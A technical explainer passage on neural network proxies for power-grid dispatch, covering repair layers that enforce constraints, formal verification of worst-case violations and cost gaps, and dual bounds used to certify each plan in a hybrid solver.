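The raw output (70, 25) is 5 MW short and leaves 65 MW of capacity unused, so η = 5/65. Each generator's output rises by this fraction of its spare capacity, which is about 0.8 MW for A (10 MW spare) and 4.2 MW for B (55 MW spare). The repaired plan is (70.8, 29.2). If the total is too high, every output falls by the same percentage.

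As long as demand is below total capacity, η lies between 0 and 1, so each repaired output lies between the raw output and the generator's limit. The increases add up to η times the unused capacity, which equals the shortfall, so the repaired outputs meet demand. The layer needs only a few additions and multiplications per generator, and the same approach works for any problem that limits each decision to a range and constrains one weighted total.

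The formula ignores cost, and the repaired plan costs about 1,585, or 13.2% more than the best plan. Projection would have given a gap of 10.7%, and adding all 5 MW to the cheaper generator would have given 7.1%. Training can largely compensate for this if it measures the cost of the repaired plan instead of the raw one. If the network sets A to 80 MW and B to anything below 20 MW, A has no unused capacity, B supplies the whole shortfall, and the repaired plan is the best one. A raw output of (80, 30) shrinks to (72.7, 27.3), with a gap of 10.4%. A network can learn to avoid such outputs if it is trained with the layer in place; otherwise, training does not penalise the extra cost that the repair introduces.

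A second layer enforces reserve capacity. Suppose the grid needs 40 MW of reserve and each generator can hold up to 25 MW. In the plan (80, 20), A has no spare capacity, so the reserve is only 25 MW. The layer moves 15 MW of production from A to B, giving the plan (65, 35). A can then hold 15 MW in reserve and B 25 MW, and total production is unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove that the layer always meets the reserve requirement if any plan can.

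### Speed, remaining violations and cost

Grontas and colleagues compared Πnet with DC3, with a general-purpose projection layer from the software library JAXopt, and with the solver IPOPT. Their larger problem had 1,000 decisions, 500 linear equalities, 500 linear inequalities and a non-convex cost. The median times were:

| Method | One problem | 1,024 problems |
|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | 10.2 s | 10,720 s |
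| JAXopt projection | 0.058 s | 19.4 s |
| Πnet | 0.006 s | 0.28 s |
| DC3 | 0.002 s | 0.025 s |

DC3 was the fastest, but Grontas and colleagues judged its constraint violations and costs on this problem too large for any meaningful application. They accepted an answer if no constraint was violated by more than 0.001 and the cost was within 5% of the solver's. Πnet met both conditions on the vast majority of test problems. On a smaller problem with 100 decisions, its average gap was 0.35%. IPOPT searches for a local optimum when the cost is non-convex, so these gaps are relative to a good plan that has not been proven optimal.

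Πnet's speed advantage over a solver depends heavily on the problem. On a single problem with a convex objective and 100 decisions, the solver OSQP took 0.6 milliseconds when it could reuse earlier calculations, while Πnet took 5.5 milliseconds. A user who solves one small convex problem at a time therefore has no reason to replace the solver. But when 1,024 such problems were solved at once, Πnet was almost 50 times as fast as OSQP.

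In power dispatch, the dedicated formula did better than the general methods in Van Hentenryck's experiments on a grid with 30,000 nodes, first published in 2023. DeepOPF completes the plan without correcting it.

| Method | Average gap | Inputs with supply and demand balanced | Time for 256 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network with penalties | 93.9% | 0% | 10 ms |
| DeepOPF | 9.5% | 49% | 10 ms |
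| DC3 | 0.7% | 62% | 436 ms |
| Proportional response | 0.3% | all, by construction | 12 ms |

The gaps include a charge of $3,500 for each megawatt of imbalance, so they partly measure infeasibility. DC3's remaining imbalances were small but common. On a model of the French transmission grid, DC3 balanced only 5% of the test inputs. These experiments counted a constraint as violated only if the error exceeded 100 times a solver's usual tolerance.

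The same experiments included LOOP, which maps every network output to a feasible plan by stretching a cube onto the feasible set. Its plans were always feasible but cost between 32% and 53% more than the best ones. Van Hentenryck attributes the extra cost to the mapping steering training into a poor local optimum.

The developers of the winning method ran the tests in both comparisons, and DC3 is sensitive to its settings, so another team might get better results from DC3. But more recent work supports the choice of the proportional response layer, which Klamkin and colleagues used in 2025 in the networks behind their hybrid solver. On a 9,241-node grid, those networks processed 240,000 demand patterns in 0.64 seconds, including the repairs. A conventional solver would have needed about 12 minutes, even with the work divided perfectly among 24 processors.

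### Curved physics and on/off decisions

Most of the exact methods above require a convex feasible set. The corridor with an obstacle is not convex, but repair is still easy because the plan is a single number. The obstacle covers positions from −1 to 1, so repair moves a raw output of 0.6 to 1 and one of −0.1 to −1. Repair can jump from one side of the obstacle to the other, which a continuous network cannot do by itself.

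When dispatch includes the physics of alternating current, the feasible set is curved in thousands of dimensions, and finding the closest feasible point is another non-convex problem. Chen and colleagues describe a repair that takes less computation, in which a power-flow solver adjusts the voltages and power flows. If the solver converges, the plan satisfies the physical equations, but it can still overload a line. *SLP-ProbHard* (2026) lists three methods from 2026 that handle nonlinear constraints more generally: HardNet++, SnareNet and DiffSlack. Grontas and colleagues suggest handling non-convex constraints with a series of convex approximations, but leave this to future work.

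On/off decisions cause a different problem because the gradient of a repair depends on how the repaired plan changes when the raw output changes slightly, and a switch can't change slightly. Van Hentenryck suggests letting the network work with a relaxed problem in which a switch can take any value between 0 and 1. Each switch must then be set to 0 or 1 to get a real plan. If a generator with a limit of 80 MW must supply 20 MW, the relaxed problem may set its switch to 0.25. Rounding to the nearest whole number turns the generator off and leaves 20 MW of demand unmet. Rounding up works here, but on a grid where running generators also have a minimum output, turning on too many can produce more power than is needed. Masking handles discrete choices directly, but only where the network can avoid dead ends.

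### Instances with no feasible plan

No repair can produce a feasible plan if none exists. Grontas and colleagues assume that every input has a feasible plan, and so do Klamkin and colleagues. The benchmark for Πnet and DC3 contains only feasible problems, so it does not test how the methods behave on infeasible ones.

An operator needs to know when demand exceeds what the grid can supply, and a repair layer may not report this. At a demand of 170 MW, the proportional response layer sets both generators to 80 MW and outputs a plan that is 10 MW short. The shortfall is easy to find by comparing total output with demand. The reserve layer succeeds whenever success is possible, so a reserve shortfall that remains after the repair also proves that the instance has no feasible plan. Chen and colleagues suggest using this test to screen large numbers of scenarios. An iterative method that stops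 after a fixed number of steps gives no such proof, since a remaining violation could also mean that it stopped too early.

### Constraints left out of the guarantee

A repair layer enforces only the constraints its designers specified. Grontas and colleagues used Πnet to plan paths for fleets of up to 15 vehicles, with limits on position, speed and acceleration. Each vehicle's path satisfied these limits, but the constraints did not cover collisions between vehicles, so two vehicles on feasible paths could still collide. A real fleet would need another safeguard, such as a safety filter.

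The dispatch experiments treat power-line limits in a similar way. Chen and colleagues make them soft constraints, which a plan may break at a penalty of $1,500 per megawatt. Klamkin and colleagues also allow overloads at a penalty. Both therefore call a plan feasible, even if it overloads a line, as long as it balances supply and demand, keeps the generators within their limits and, where the problem includes reserves, provides enough of them.

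Grid operators in the United States also model line limits as soft in their markets, so a conventional solver working on the same problem could return a plan with an overload too. But a solver finds the cheapest plan, so it overloads a line only if avoiding the overload would cost more than the penalty. A network can overload a line by mistake. Suppose the line from generator A can carry only 75 MW. The best plan is then (75, 25), at a cost of 1,500. If the network outputs (76, 24), the repair layer leaves the plan unchanged because the total is right, and the penalty for 1 MW of overload roughly doubles the cost.

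The mistake would stand out on a grid this small, where it produces a gap of 99%, but it might not on a large grid. If an hour of dispatch costs $1 million, an overload of 2 MW adds $3,000, or 0.3%, which is about the average gap of the best network in the table above. An operator who wants to rule out overloads has to calculate the flow on each line from the finished plan and compare it with the line's limit. In this simplified model of the grid, calculating the flows takes one matrix multiplication.

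## How can the worst answer over all inputs be bounded?

A repair layer enforces some constraints on every plan, but in dispatch it usually leaves line limits unenforced and does not limit cost. An engineer can calculate the line-limit violations and cost of one finished plan. Neural network verification covers a whole range of demands by treating the trained network as a fixed formula and proving that a property of its output holds for every input in a stated set.

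A network with two units is enough to show how this works. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum that enters it. The unit is active if z is positive, in which case it passes z on unchanged, and inactive otherwise, in which case it outputs zero. In the two-generator grid, generator A should supply all the demand up to its limit of 80 MW and then stay at that limit. Two ReLU units compute exactly this. If x is the demand in units of 80 MW, A's output in the same units is:

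y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The property to prove is that A never exceeds its limit (y ≤ 1) for every x from −1 to 2. Demand is never negative, but the wider range makes both units switch. A graph shows that the output is 0 up to x = 0, rises with x until x = 1, and then stays at 1, so the true range is 0 to 1. A verifier has to reach this conclusion from the weights alone, in networks with hundreds of inputs.

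### Interval bounds and the exact encoding

The quickest method, interval arithmetic, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network. Since x lies in [−1, 2], the first unit's output lies in [0, 2]. The second unit's input, x − 1, lies in [−2, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1]. The difference is then at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are valid but loose, because the method does not track that both units use the same x. An output of 2, which would mean that A produces 160 MW, would require x to be 2 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second.

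An exact method keeps the connection by writing the network as constraints in an optimisation problem. Let h be a unit's output, and let l and u be limits on its input z, with l below zero and u above it. A switch b, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is active:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u × b
- h ≤ z − l × (1 − b)

If b = 1, the last line becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. If b = 0, the third line becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0. Everything else in the network is a weighted sum, which is already linear, so the whole network becomes a mixed-integer linear program, the same kind of problem as dispatch with generators that can be switched on and off. A conventional solver can maximise y over all allowed x. In the example it finds a maximum of 1, proves that no x gives more, and returns an x that attains it.

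The limits l and u have to be valid, or the program would exclude things the network can do. They should also be close to the true limits, because the solver computes bounds along the way by letting the switches take fractional values, and wide limits make those bounds weak. In the example, fractional switches give y ≤ 4/3. Verifiers therefore often tighten l and u beforehand by solving two smaller optimisation problems for each unit.

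### Bound propagation and branch and bound

A network with three layers of 50 units has 150 switches and more than 10⁴⁵ combinations of them, and finding the exact maximum is NP-hard in general. CROWN, a method for bound propagation, avoids the switches. It encloses each unit between two straight lines:

α × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the unit's graph. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has a bound that depends only on the network's input. For the example, this gives:

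y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 − α(x − 1)

A straight line is highest at one end of its range, so its maximum is easy to find. But the result depends on the slope, α. A common quick rule sets α to 0 here, which gives y ≤ 2, no better than the intervals. An improved version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent. The best slope is 2/3, which gives y ≤ 4/3. Adjusting the slopes also raises the lower bound from −1 to −1/3.

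The property y ≤ 1 is true, but a bound of 4/3 does not prove it. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, call such methods incomplete, because they can end with the verdict "unknown". Branch and bound, which exact solvers use on planning problems, can resolve that verdict by splitting the inputs into cases. A split on the sign of the second unit's input gives two:

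- **x ≤ 1.** The second unit is inactive, so y = ReLU(x), which lies between 0 and 1.
- **x ≥ 1.** Both units are active, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Together, the cases give the true range of 0 to 1. In the second case x has to cancel, so intervals alone would still give too wide a range, 0 to 2.

β-CROWN carries out this search on a graphics processor, with extra multipliers that carry the condition of each case into the bounds. A case needs no further splitting once its bound is good enough, so the search usually skips most of the combinations. With enough time, it ends either with a proof or with an input that breaks the property. A later extension, GenBaB, also splits functions other than ReLU, such as the squares in power-flow equations.

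### The worst violation in dispatch

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, were the first to apply the exact encoding to a neural optimiser. They trained networks for a simplified, linear version of dispatch on grids with 9 to 300 nodes. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The networks had three layers of 50 units and predicted the output of every generator except one, which covered the remaining demand.

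To find the worst violation, they added a variable for the amount by which a generator or line exceeds its limit, and used a solver to maximise it over all allowed demands. They then compared the result with the worst violation among the 100,000 demands used for training and testing. All figures are averages over five networks.

| Grid | Highest total demand (MW) | Generator violation: sampled / proven worst (MW) | Line violation: sampled / proven worst (MW) |
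|---|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes | 1,251 | 4.2 / 23.7 | 0 / 0 |
| 118 nodes | 4,242 | 149.4 / 997.8 | 15.6 / 510.8 |
| 300 nodes | 23,526 | 474.5 / 3,658.5 | 692.7 / 3,449.3 |

The networks' average prediction error was less than 1% of the generators' ranges, so they would have looked very good in ordinary testing. But on the 118-node grid, the worst line overload was almost 33 times the worst in the samples. On the 57-node grid, the solver proved that no allowed demand leads to an overloaded line. Solving the two programs took 1.4 minutes on average on a laptop, after 3.4 minutes of tightening the limits l and u.

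These networks had no repair layer. A proportional response layer would now rule out the generator violations by construction, so the line violations are more relevant to current designs.

The proofs may not cover every input, so the true worst violations may be higher than those in the table. To keep the programs small, Venzke and colleagues fixed every unit that was always active, or always inactive, on the 100,000 samples, which was 56.5% of the units on average. An input outside the samples could still switch one of these units, and the program would then not represent the network correctly.

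The worst inputs lay at the edge of the allowed range. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed the range for each load from 60–100% to 68–92% on three of the grids, without retraining the networks, every worst-case figure fell to less than a fifth of its original value. They conclude that developers should train a network on a wider range of demands than it will meet in use. This is easy to do, but the range cannot always be widened upwards, because loads above 100% frequently left these grids with no feasible plan.

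### The worst gap and the two-level problem

A bound on cost is harder to get than a bound on violations. To know how far a plan is from the best one, the verifier has to know the best one, and that changes with the input. In the notation used for the planning problem itself, where f is the network and c the cost, the worst-case gap is:

maximise over x: c(x, f(x)) − best cost for x

Here the gap is a difference in money instead of a percentage. The best cost has no formula because finding it requires solving an optimisation problem. The task therefore looks like a two-level program, in which the outer level chooses the demand that makes the gap largest and the inner level finds the best plan for that demand.

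Venzke and colleagues replaced the inner problem with its optimality conditions, a list of equations and inequalities that only a best plan satisfies. Some of these conditions require that either a limit is reached or relaxing it would save nothing, and each of these needs another switch. For the grids with 162 and 300 nodes, the solver could not finish within three hours. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis used the same kind of formulation in 2021. This formulation works only if the inner problem is convex, because otherwise a plan can satisfy the optimality conditions without being the best.

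Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, from the group behind the proportional response layer, found that the inner level is unnecessary. Their version has one level:

maximise over x and y: c(x, f(x)) − c(x, y), where y is any feasible plan for x

The problem no longer needs a constraint requiring the comparison plan y to be the best one. Suppose the network answers a demand of 100 MW with the plan (70, 30), which costs 1,600. Subtracting the cost of the comparison plan gives −200 if y is (60, 40), which costs 1,800, and +200 if y is (80, 20), which costs 1,400. The solver maximises this difference, so it will choose the cheapest comparison plan even without the constraint.

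When the solver finishes, its comparison plan must be the best one for the demand it chose. If it were not, a cheaper feasible plan would exist for the same demand, and swapping it in would make the difference larger than the maximum the solver had already found. The argument does not require the problem to be convex, so it also holds for problems with on/off decisions.

Whether the inner level can be dropped depends on what the verifier measures. Venzke and colleagues also calculated the largest distance between the network's plan and the best plan. That calculation needs the inner level, because without it the solver could choose any feasible plan for the comparison and would pick the one farthest from the network's, however expensive it was.

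A verifier must also include the repair layer, since the repaired plan is the one that will be used. Chen and colleagues used a layer that raises or lowers all generators by the same amount, stops each one at its limits, and continues until supply meets demand. They wrote this layer as linear constraints with switches too.

### How far exact gap verification reaches

Chen and colleagues tested both formulations on four grids. Total demand could rise or fall by a set percentage, and each load could vary independently by a further 5%. On the largest grid, with 1,354 nodes, the one-level program had 1,353 switches and the two-level program had 7,281.

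On the 300-node grid, the new one-level program was faster than the two-level program, but verification became far slower for both as the range of demand widened. With total demand varying by up to 2%, the one-level program took 421 seconds and the two-level program 1,303. At 5%, they took 10,508 and 17,585 seconds, and at 10%, neither finished within the six-hour limit. On the 1,354-node grid, neither finished even with total demand fixed.

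A solver that runs out of time still provides the worst gap it has found so far and a proven upper bound on the gap. The true worst case lies between the two.

| Grid | Variation in total demand | Worst gap found | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 nodes | ±5% | $0.65 million | $0.65 million |
| 300 nodes | ±10% | $0.60 million | $3.8 million |
| 300 nodes | ±20% | $0.58 million | $9.3 million |
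| 1,354 nodes | none | $0.38 million | $26 million |
| 1,354 nodes | ±20% | $0.58 million | $236 million |

In the last row, the bound is about 400 times the worst gap found, which makes it useless for deciding whether to trust the network. The "found" column is not reliable for the unfinished runs either. Every demand in the ±5% range also belongs to the ±10% range, so the worst gap at ±10% must be at least $0.65 million. After six hours, the solver had found only $0.60 million. (The gaps include a charge for overloaded lines, so a large gap can come from an overload as well as from expensive power.)

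Chen and colleagues also searched for bad inputs with a gradient attack, which repeatedly changes the demand in the direction that increases the gap. On the 300-node grid at ±1%, the attack took 7 seconds to find a gap within 0.4% of the true worst case, while the solver took 166 seconds to establish the true worst case. On the 118-node grid at ±20%, the attack found a gap of about $6,000 when the true worst case was about $69,000, so failing to find a large gap this way is weak evidence that none exists.

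The method can also handle non-convex problems such as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. The older reformulation does not apply here because each item is either in or out. The network scores the items, and the repair step adds them in order of score until the bag is full. The solver must also represent this sorting, which takes a table of switches with one row and one column for each item.

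| Items | ±1% | ±5% | ±10% | ±20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89 s | 117 s | 643 s | unsolved |
| 80 | 1,928 s | 5,998 s | unsolved | unsolved |

The percentages show how far the bag's capacity and the items' values could vary. An 80-item knapsack is small for real planning, and ordinary solvers handle much larger ones. Verifying the network here takes far more computation than solving the problems it was meant to solve faster. The proof can still be worthwhile if it finishes, because it is needed only once and the network may run millions of times.

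### Training a network to have a provable worst case

Modelling the full physics of alternating current in dispatch adds products and square roots to the network's formula. A mixed-integer linear program cannot represent them exactly, and the nonlinear programs that can are often too hard to solve. Giraud and colleagues instead used bound propagation and added the bounds to the training loss. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis had earlier run the exact encoding during training, but this required several networks and a computationally demanding optimisation at every step. CROWN's bounds take little compute and have gradients, so training can reduce them like any other loss.

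Giraud and colleagues compared two kinds of network. The first, the *power network*, outputs each generator's power and voltage, and a conventional power-flow solver then calculates the rest of the grid's state. Supply and demand balance exactly whenever this solver converges. But the solver uses repeated approximation instead of a fixed formula, so bounds can't be carried through it. Verification therefore covers only the generators' power and voltage, not the lines.

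The second, the *voltage network*, outputs the voltage at every node. Line currents and generator outputs follow from the voltages by fixed formulas, so a verifier can check every limit. However, supply and demand no longer balance exactly at each node.

CROWN also needs linear bounds on the formulas. For products, Giraud and colleagues used the standard McCormick relaxation, which bounds a product by four linear inequalities based on the range of each factor. If both factors range from 0 to 1 and both equal 0.5, the inequalities allow any product from 0 to 0.5, while the true value is 0.25. Narrower ranges give tighter bounds. Training therefore first reduced the worst violations of the voltage and current limits, and added the generator limits, which depend on products of voltage and current, only after 300 of the 1,000 passes through the data.

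After training, they ran the full verifier, which combines optimised slopes with branch and bound. The verifier can only check whether a given bound holds, such as whether the violation always stays below 2, so they used binary search to narrow down the worst violation. They ran the search for up to 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the two larger ones. If the verifier ran out of time, they kept the last proven bound.

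The table lists figures for the voltage networks, first with ordinary training and then with training that uses worst-case bounds. The figures are in "per unit", which grid engineers use to express a quantity as a multiple of a reference value. The reference value is the nominal voltage for voltage and usually 100 MW for power.

| Grid | Voltage violation, proven bound | Line violation, proven bound | Generator power violation, proven bound | Generator power violation, worst in 5,000 tests |
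|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0 | 68.9 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.30 |
| 118 nodes | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 | 71.0 → 2.32 | 1.21 → 1.48 |
| 300 nodes | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 | 171.9 → 17.2 | 3.80 → 3.70 |
| 793 nodes | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 0.75 → 0.76 |

The proven bounds fell greatly, and on the 57-node grid the new network cannot overload any line at any demand in the tested range. The power networks improved less, with their bounds on generator power falling by 45% to 89%, although the bounds on generator voltage fell to 0.1 or less.

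It is less clear how much the voltage networks themselves improved. On the 793-node grid, a violation of 3,820 would correspond to about 382,000 MW, nearly 29 times the grid's whole nominal demand. No network trained on this grid is likely to output such a plan, so most of that figure probably comes from loose bounds. Giraud and colleagues also attribute the extreme figures to loose bounds, as well as to the time limit. The worst generator violation in the tests barely changed on this grid and rose on three of the four grids, so for generator power, the tests do not support their argument that the new networks have learned the feasible plans more precisely. Training has certainly made the networks much easier to verify, which is valuable in itself because an operator learns far more from a bound of 4.66 than from one of 3,820.

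The remaining bounds are too high for use. A voltage violation of 0.35 means that a node could be outside its permitted range by 35% of the nominal voltage, when that range usually extends only 5 or 10% on either side. Giraud and colleagues say this violation may need to fall further before operators could adopt such networks widely. They are less concerned about the generator violations, since an operator can hold each generator at its limit. But doing so changes the total supply, so another generator has to make up the difference, and the verified line flows no longer apply.

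Some of the remaining violations are also concentrated in a few components. On the 118-node grid, more than 70% of the generator limits had worst-case violations below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, while one generator could exceed its limit by 10.8%. The training loss averages over all components, so training can leave a large violation in one of them.

The method had little effect on the voltage network's accuracy on cost, which fell from 97.8% to 95.8% on the 300-node grid and rose from 97.4% to 98.8% on the 793-node grid. The match between supply and demand at individual nodes suffered more. On the largest grid, it fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power, the kind that does useful work. Training the voltage network on that grid took 28 hours instead of 20, while the extra training time for the power networks was negligible.

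### How large a network can be verified?

The main public test of verification tools is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Giraud and colleagues used, won in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

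The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The organisers include problems that may be too hard, so its inclusion doesn't mean that a tool can prove anything interesting about it. The size of a network is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some problems for the largest network allow only one pixel to change. A set of networks that act as safety certificates for controllers has only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, but the tools must prove a property over the entire state space.

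Dispatch falls between these extremes. One problem set in the competition, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos, contains networks for AC dispatch with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and up to 402 inputs. A second part of each network calculates how far the plan violates physical and operational limits. The tools must prove that these violations stay below a threshold when the loads vary around a known starting point. This is a weaker claim than a bound over all demands from 60% to 100%.

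Even networks trained to be verifiable can take too long to verify. One competitor ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. About 5% of the runs timed out overall, and 14% did for one network. Each question covered only small changes to a single image, so a guarantee over all of a planner's inputs is likely to be harder to obtain.

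A verifier can also be wrong. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on that input, but there is usually no check this simple when the verifier reports that a property holds. The competition therefore deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, and it includes problems with hidden counterexamples and others with known answers. Ladner and colleagues also note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. An input very close to a limit can satisfy the property on one machine and break it on another, so an operator would want a proof that leaves some margin.

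### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Klamkin and colleagues object that such proofs are too pessimistic, and their objection is strong if the worst input almost never occurs. Venzke and colleagues let each load vary independently between 60% and 100%, so their worst case could be a demand in which one district is at its peak while a neighbouring district is at its minimum. Real loads tend to rise and fall together. Giraud and colleagues used training data with a correlation of 0.75 between loads, but they verified the networks over the full range of combinations, including those that would almost never appear in that data.

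This is an argument against a particular set of inputs, which the engineer chooses. Chen and colleagues let total demand across the grid rise and fall, but let each load vary only 5% around it. The worst case in that set is a demand that an operator might really see, and on the 300-node grid it still cost $0.65 million more than the best plan. Restricting the set is risky because the guarantee covers only the inputs in it. A storm or a blackout in one district can produce combinations that an engineer left out as unrealistic.

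Loose bounds also make worst-case estimates pessimistic, and choosing inputs better removes only part of this pessimism. When Giraud and colleagues narrowed the range of demand until it was very small, the bounds for the voltage networks still included large violations. A network's output can hardly vary over such a small range, so these violations mostly reflect the method of proof. An engineer can tell a real violation from a loose bound if the verifier also returns an input that causes the violation. If that input is a demand that overloads a line, the engineer can rerun it, judge whether it is plausible and add it to the training data. Without such an input, the bound is not evidence that the network ever violates a limit.

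Testing on samples cannot replace a proven bound, because it underestimates the worst violation. In the experiments by Venzke and colleagues, the proven worst violations were on average 6.7 times the worst found in 100,000 samples. An operator who based reserves on the sampled figure would have far too little for the worst demand.

How useful a bound is therefore depends on its size. For the 57-node grid, Giraud and colleagues proved that no demand in the range leads to an overloaded line, so nobody has to estimate how likely an overload is. For the 793-node grid, they proved only that a voltage violation cannot exceed 0.35. An operator could not reject the neural network on that basis, because violations under real demand may never come close to that figure. But the operator could not rely on the network without checking each plan as it is produced.

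## How can each answer be certified as it is produced?

An operator can check a finished plan's constraints by direct calculation, and can judge its cost against a dual bound, which is a proven lower limit on the cost of any plan. If that limit is 1,396, a plan that costs 1,410 is at most about 1% more expensive than the best one, even if the best one is unknown.

### Any price gives a bound

In the two-generator grid, demand is 100 MW and the best plan costs 1,400. If an outside market bought and sold any amount of power at 28 per MWh, the generators would no longer have to match demand, because the market would cover the difference. Every plan that meets demand without the market would still be available at its old cost, so the cheapest plan with the market would cost no more than 1,400.

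With the market, the cheapest plan is easy to find, because the operator can decide on each generator separately. A's power costs 10, which is less than the market price of 28, so A runs at its limit of 80 MW. B's power costs 30, so B stays off. The other 20 MW come from the market for 560. The total is 1,360, so no plan that meets demand can cost less.

The same argument works at any price. A price of 20 gives a bound of 1,200, a price of 40 gives 800, and a price of 30 gives 1,400, which equals the best cost. A bad price only makes the bound looser, so even a price guessed by a network gives a valid bound.

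This property is called weak duality. A general linear program minimises c·y subject to My ≥ b, where y is the plan and each row of M is one rule. Give each rule a weight of zero or more, chosen so that the weighted rules add up to the cost (Mᵀw = c). A list of weights w that meets these conditions is called dual feasible. Then, for every feasible plan y:

c·y = w·(My) ≥ w·b

In the example, the price of 28 is the weight on the demand rule. It goes with a weight of 18 on A's upper limit and a weight of 2 on B's lower limit:

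10A + 30B = 28(A + B) − 18A + 2B ≥ 28 × 100 − 18 × 80 + 0 = 1,360

Anyone can check this line without knowing where the 28 came from, so the three weights are a certificate for the bound.

Weights guessed at random would almost never add up to the cost. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2024), in *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization*, avoid this problem when every decision has an upper and a lower limit, as physical quantities usually do. Their network predicts only the weights on the other rules. A formula then assigns any cost those weights leave uncovered to the lower limit (30 − 28 = 2 for B) and any excess to the upper limit (28 − 10 = 18 for A). They prove that this completion gives the strongest bound possible for the predicted weights, and extend the approach to curved convex constraints.

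Training maximises the average bound, so it needs no solved examples. On knapsack problems that allow fractions of items, the bounds were on average 0.07% to 1.93% away from the best value, depending on the problem's size, and never more than 3.3% away. On a nonlinear production-planning problem, the averages were between 0.2% and 1.0%, but the worst bound was 21.7% off. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck also tried DC3, the completion-and-correction method, on the dual of the production problem. Its weights often violated the inequalities they had to satisfy, and even a small violation means the bound is no longer guaranteed.

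### Accept the plan or call the solver

The certified gap compares a plan with the bound:

certified gap = (cost of the plan − bound) / bound

If the bound is positive, this is never smaller than the true optimality gap. The table applies it to two possible answers for a demand of 100 MW, after the proportional response layer has repaired each raw output.

| Raw output (MW) | Cost after repair | Price | Bound | Certified gap | True gap |
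|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 25) | 1,585 | 28 | 1,360 | 16.5% | 13.2% |
| (79.5, 20.4) | 1,410 | 29.8 | 1,396 | 1.0% | 0.7% |

An operator with a tolerance of 2% would accept the plan that costs 1,410 and replace the other with a solver's plan.

The certified gap includes the errors of both the plan and the bound. The plan that costs 1,585 is 185 above the optimum, and its bound is 40 below the optimum. Even an optimal plan can therefore fail the test if its bound is too low. With a price of 20, the optimal plan has a certified gap of 16.7%, so the solver would run unnecessarily. A bad price can waste time in this way, but it cannot make a bad plan pass.

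Klamkin and colleagues built their hybrid solver around this test. One network predicts the generators' outputs, which the repair layer corrects. Another predicts the price of power and a weight for every line, and the formula from Tanneau and Van Hentenryck computes the remaining values. If the certified gap is within the user's tolerance, the program returns the plan. Otherwise, it passes the instance to a conventional solver, so every answer is within the tolerance.

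The training loss is the average gap between the plan's cost and the bound. The cost depends only on one network and the bound only on the other, so each network learns as if it were training alone. The gap also shows how good the pair is without the solved examples this normally requires, so training can begin at once and use new random demands in every round. Klamkin and colleagues also tried a loss that counts only the part of the gap above a 1% target, since a plan that already meets the target needs no improvement.

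They tested the system on 240,000 demand patterns, equivalent to simulating 10,000 versions of one day hour by hour. The table shows how many times faster the hybrid solver was than the conventional one. The first number in each cell is for the ordinary loss and the second is for the loss with the 1% target.

| Grid | Tolerance 0.5% | Tolerance 1% | Tolerance 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 nodes | 168 / 2 | 589 / 1,783 | 1,646 / 2,164 |
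| 2,869 nodes | 109 / 50 | 333 / 388 | 1,673 / 1,799 |
| 9,241 nodes | 82 / 64 | 707 / 925 | 959 / 1,113 |

The targeted loss was better at tolerances of 1% and 2% but worse at 0.5%. On the smallest grid, it gave almost no speedup at 0.5%, because training did not reward reducing gaps below 1%.

The speedup depends almost entirely on how often the solver has to run. If 1% of the cases go to the solver, the system can be at most 100 times faster than the solver alone. On the largest grid, the reported times imply that about 1% of the cases failed the test with the ordinary loss and a tolerance of 0.5%. With the targeted loss and a tolerance of 1%, only about 40 of the 240,000 cases failed, assuming that each took the solver an average amount of time. With a tolerance of 2%, the hybrid solver was about as fast as the networks alone, so the guarantee added almost no time.

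### What is a thousandfold speedup worth?

In some ways, the comparison favours the conventional solver. Klamkin and colleagues divided its work perfectly among 24 processors and left out the time needed to set up each problem. Their solver also added line limits only when a trial plan broke them, which made it about 250 times as fast as a standard formulation on the largest grid. But the networks ran on an H200, a powerful data-centre graphics processor, so the ratios reflect differences in hardware as well as methods.

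The conventional solver also started every case from scratch. Klamkin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a predicted starting point made solvers 2 to 25 times faster. Even if the conventional solver were 25 times faster, the hybrid solver would still be about 37 times faster than it on the largest grid at a tolerance of 1%.

Training took 70 minutes on that grid, about as long as the conventional solver needs for six batches of 240,000 cases. On the smallest grid, training took as long as the solver needs for 18 batches. Training therefore soon saves time for an engineer who runs simulations every day, but not for one who runs a single study.

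The benefit for a single dispatch is much smaller. The reported times imply that the conventional solver takes about 0.07 seconds per case on one processor, even on the largest grid. An operator who needs one plan every five minutes could easily wait that long. Real dispatch problems have more constraints than this model and may take longer, but the experiment mainly supports using the hybrid solver for large batches.

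### An earlier version in a car

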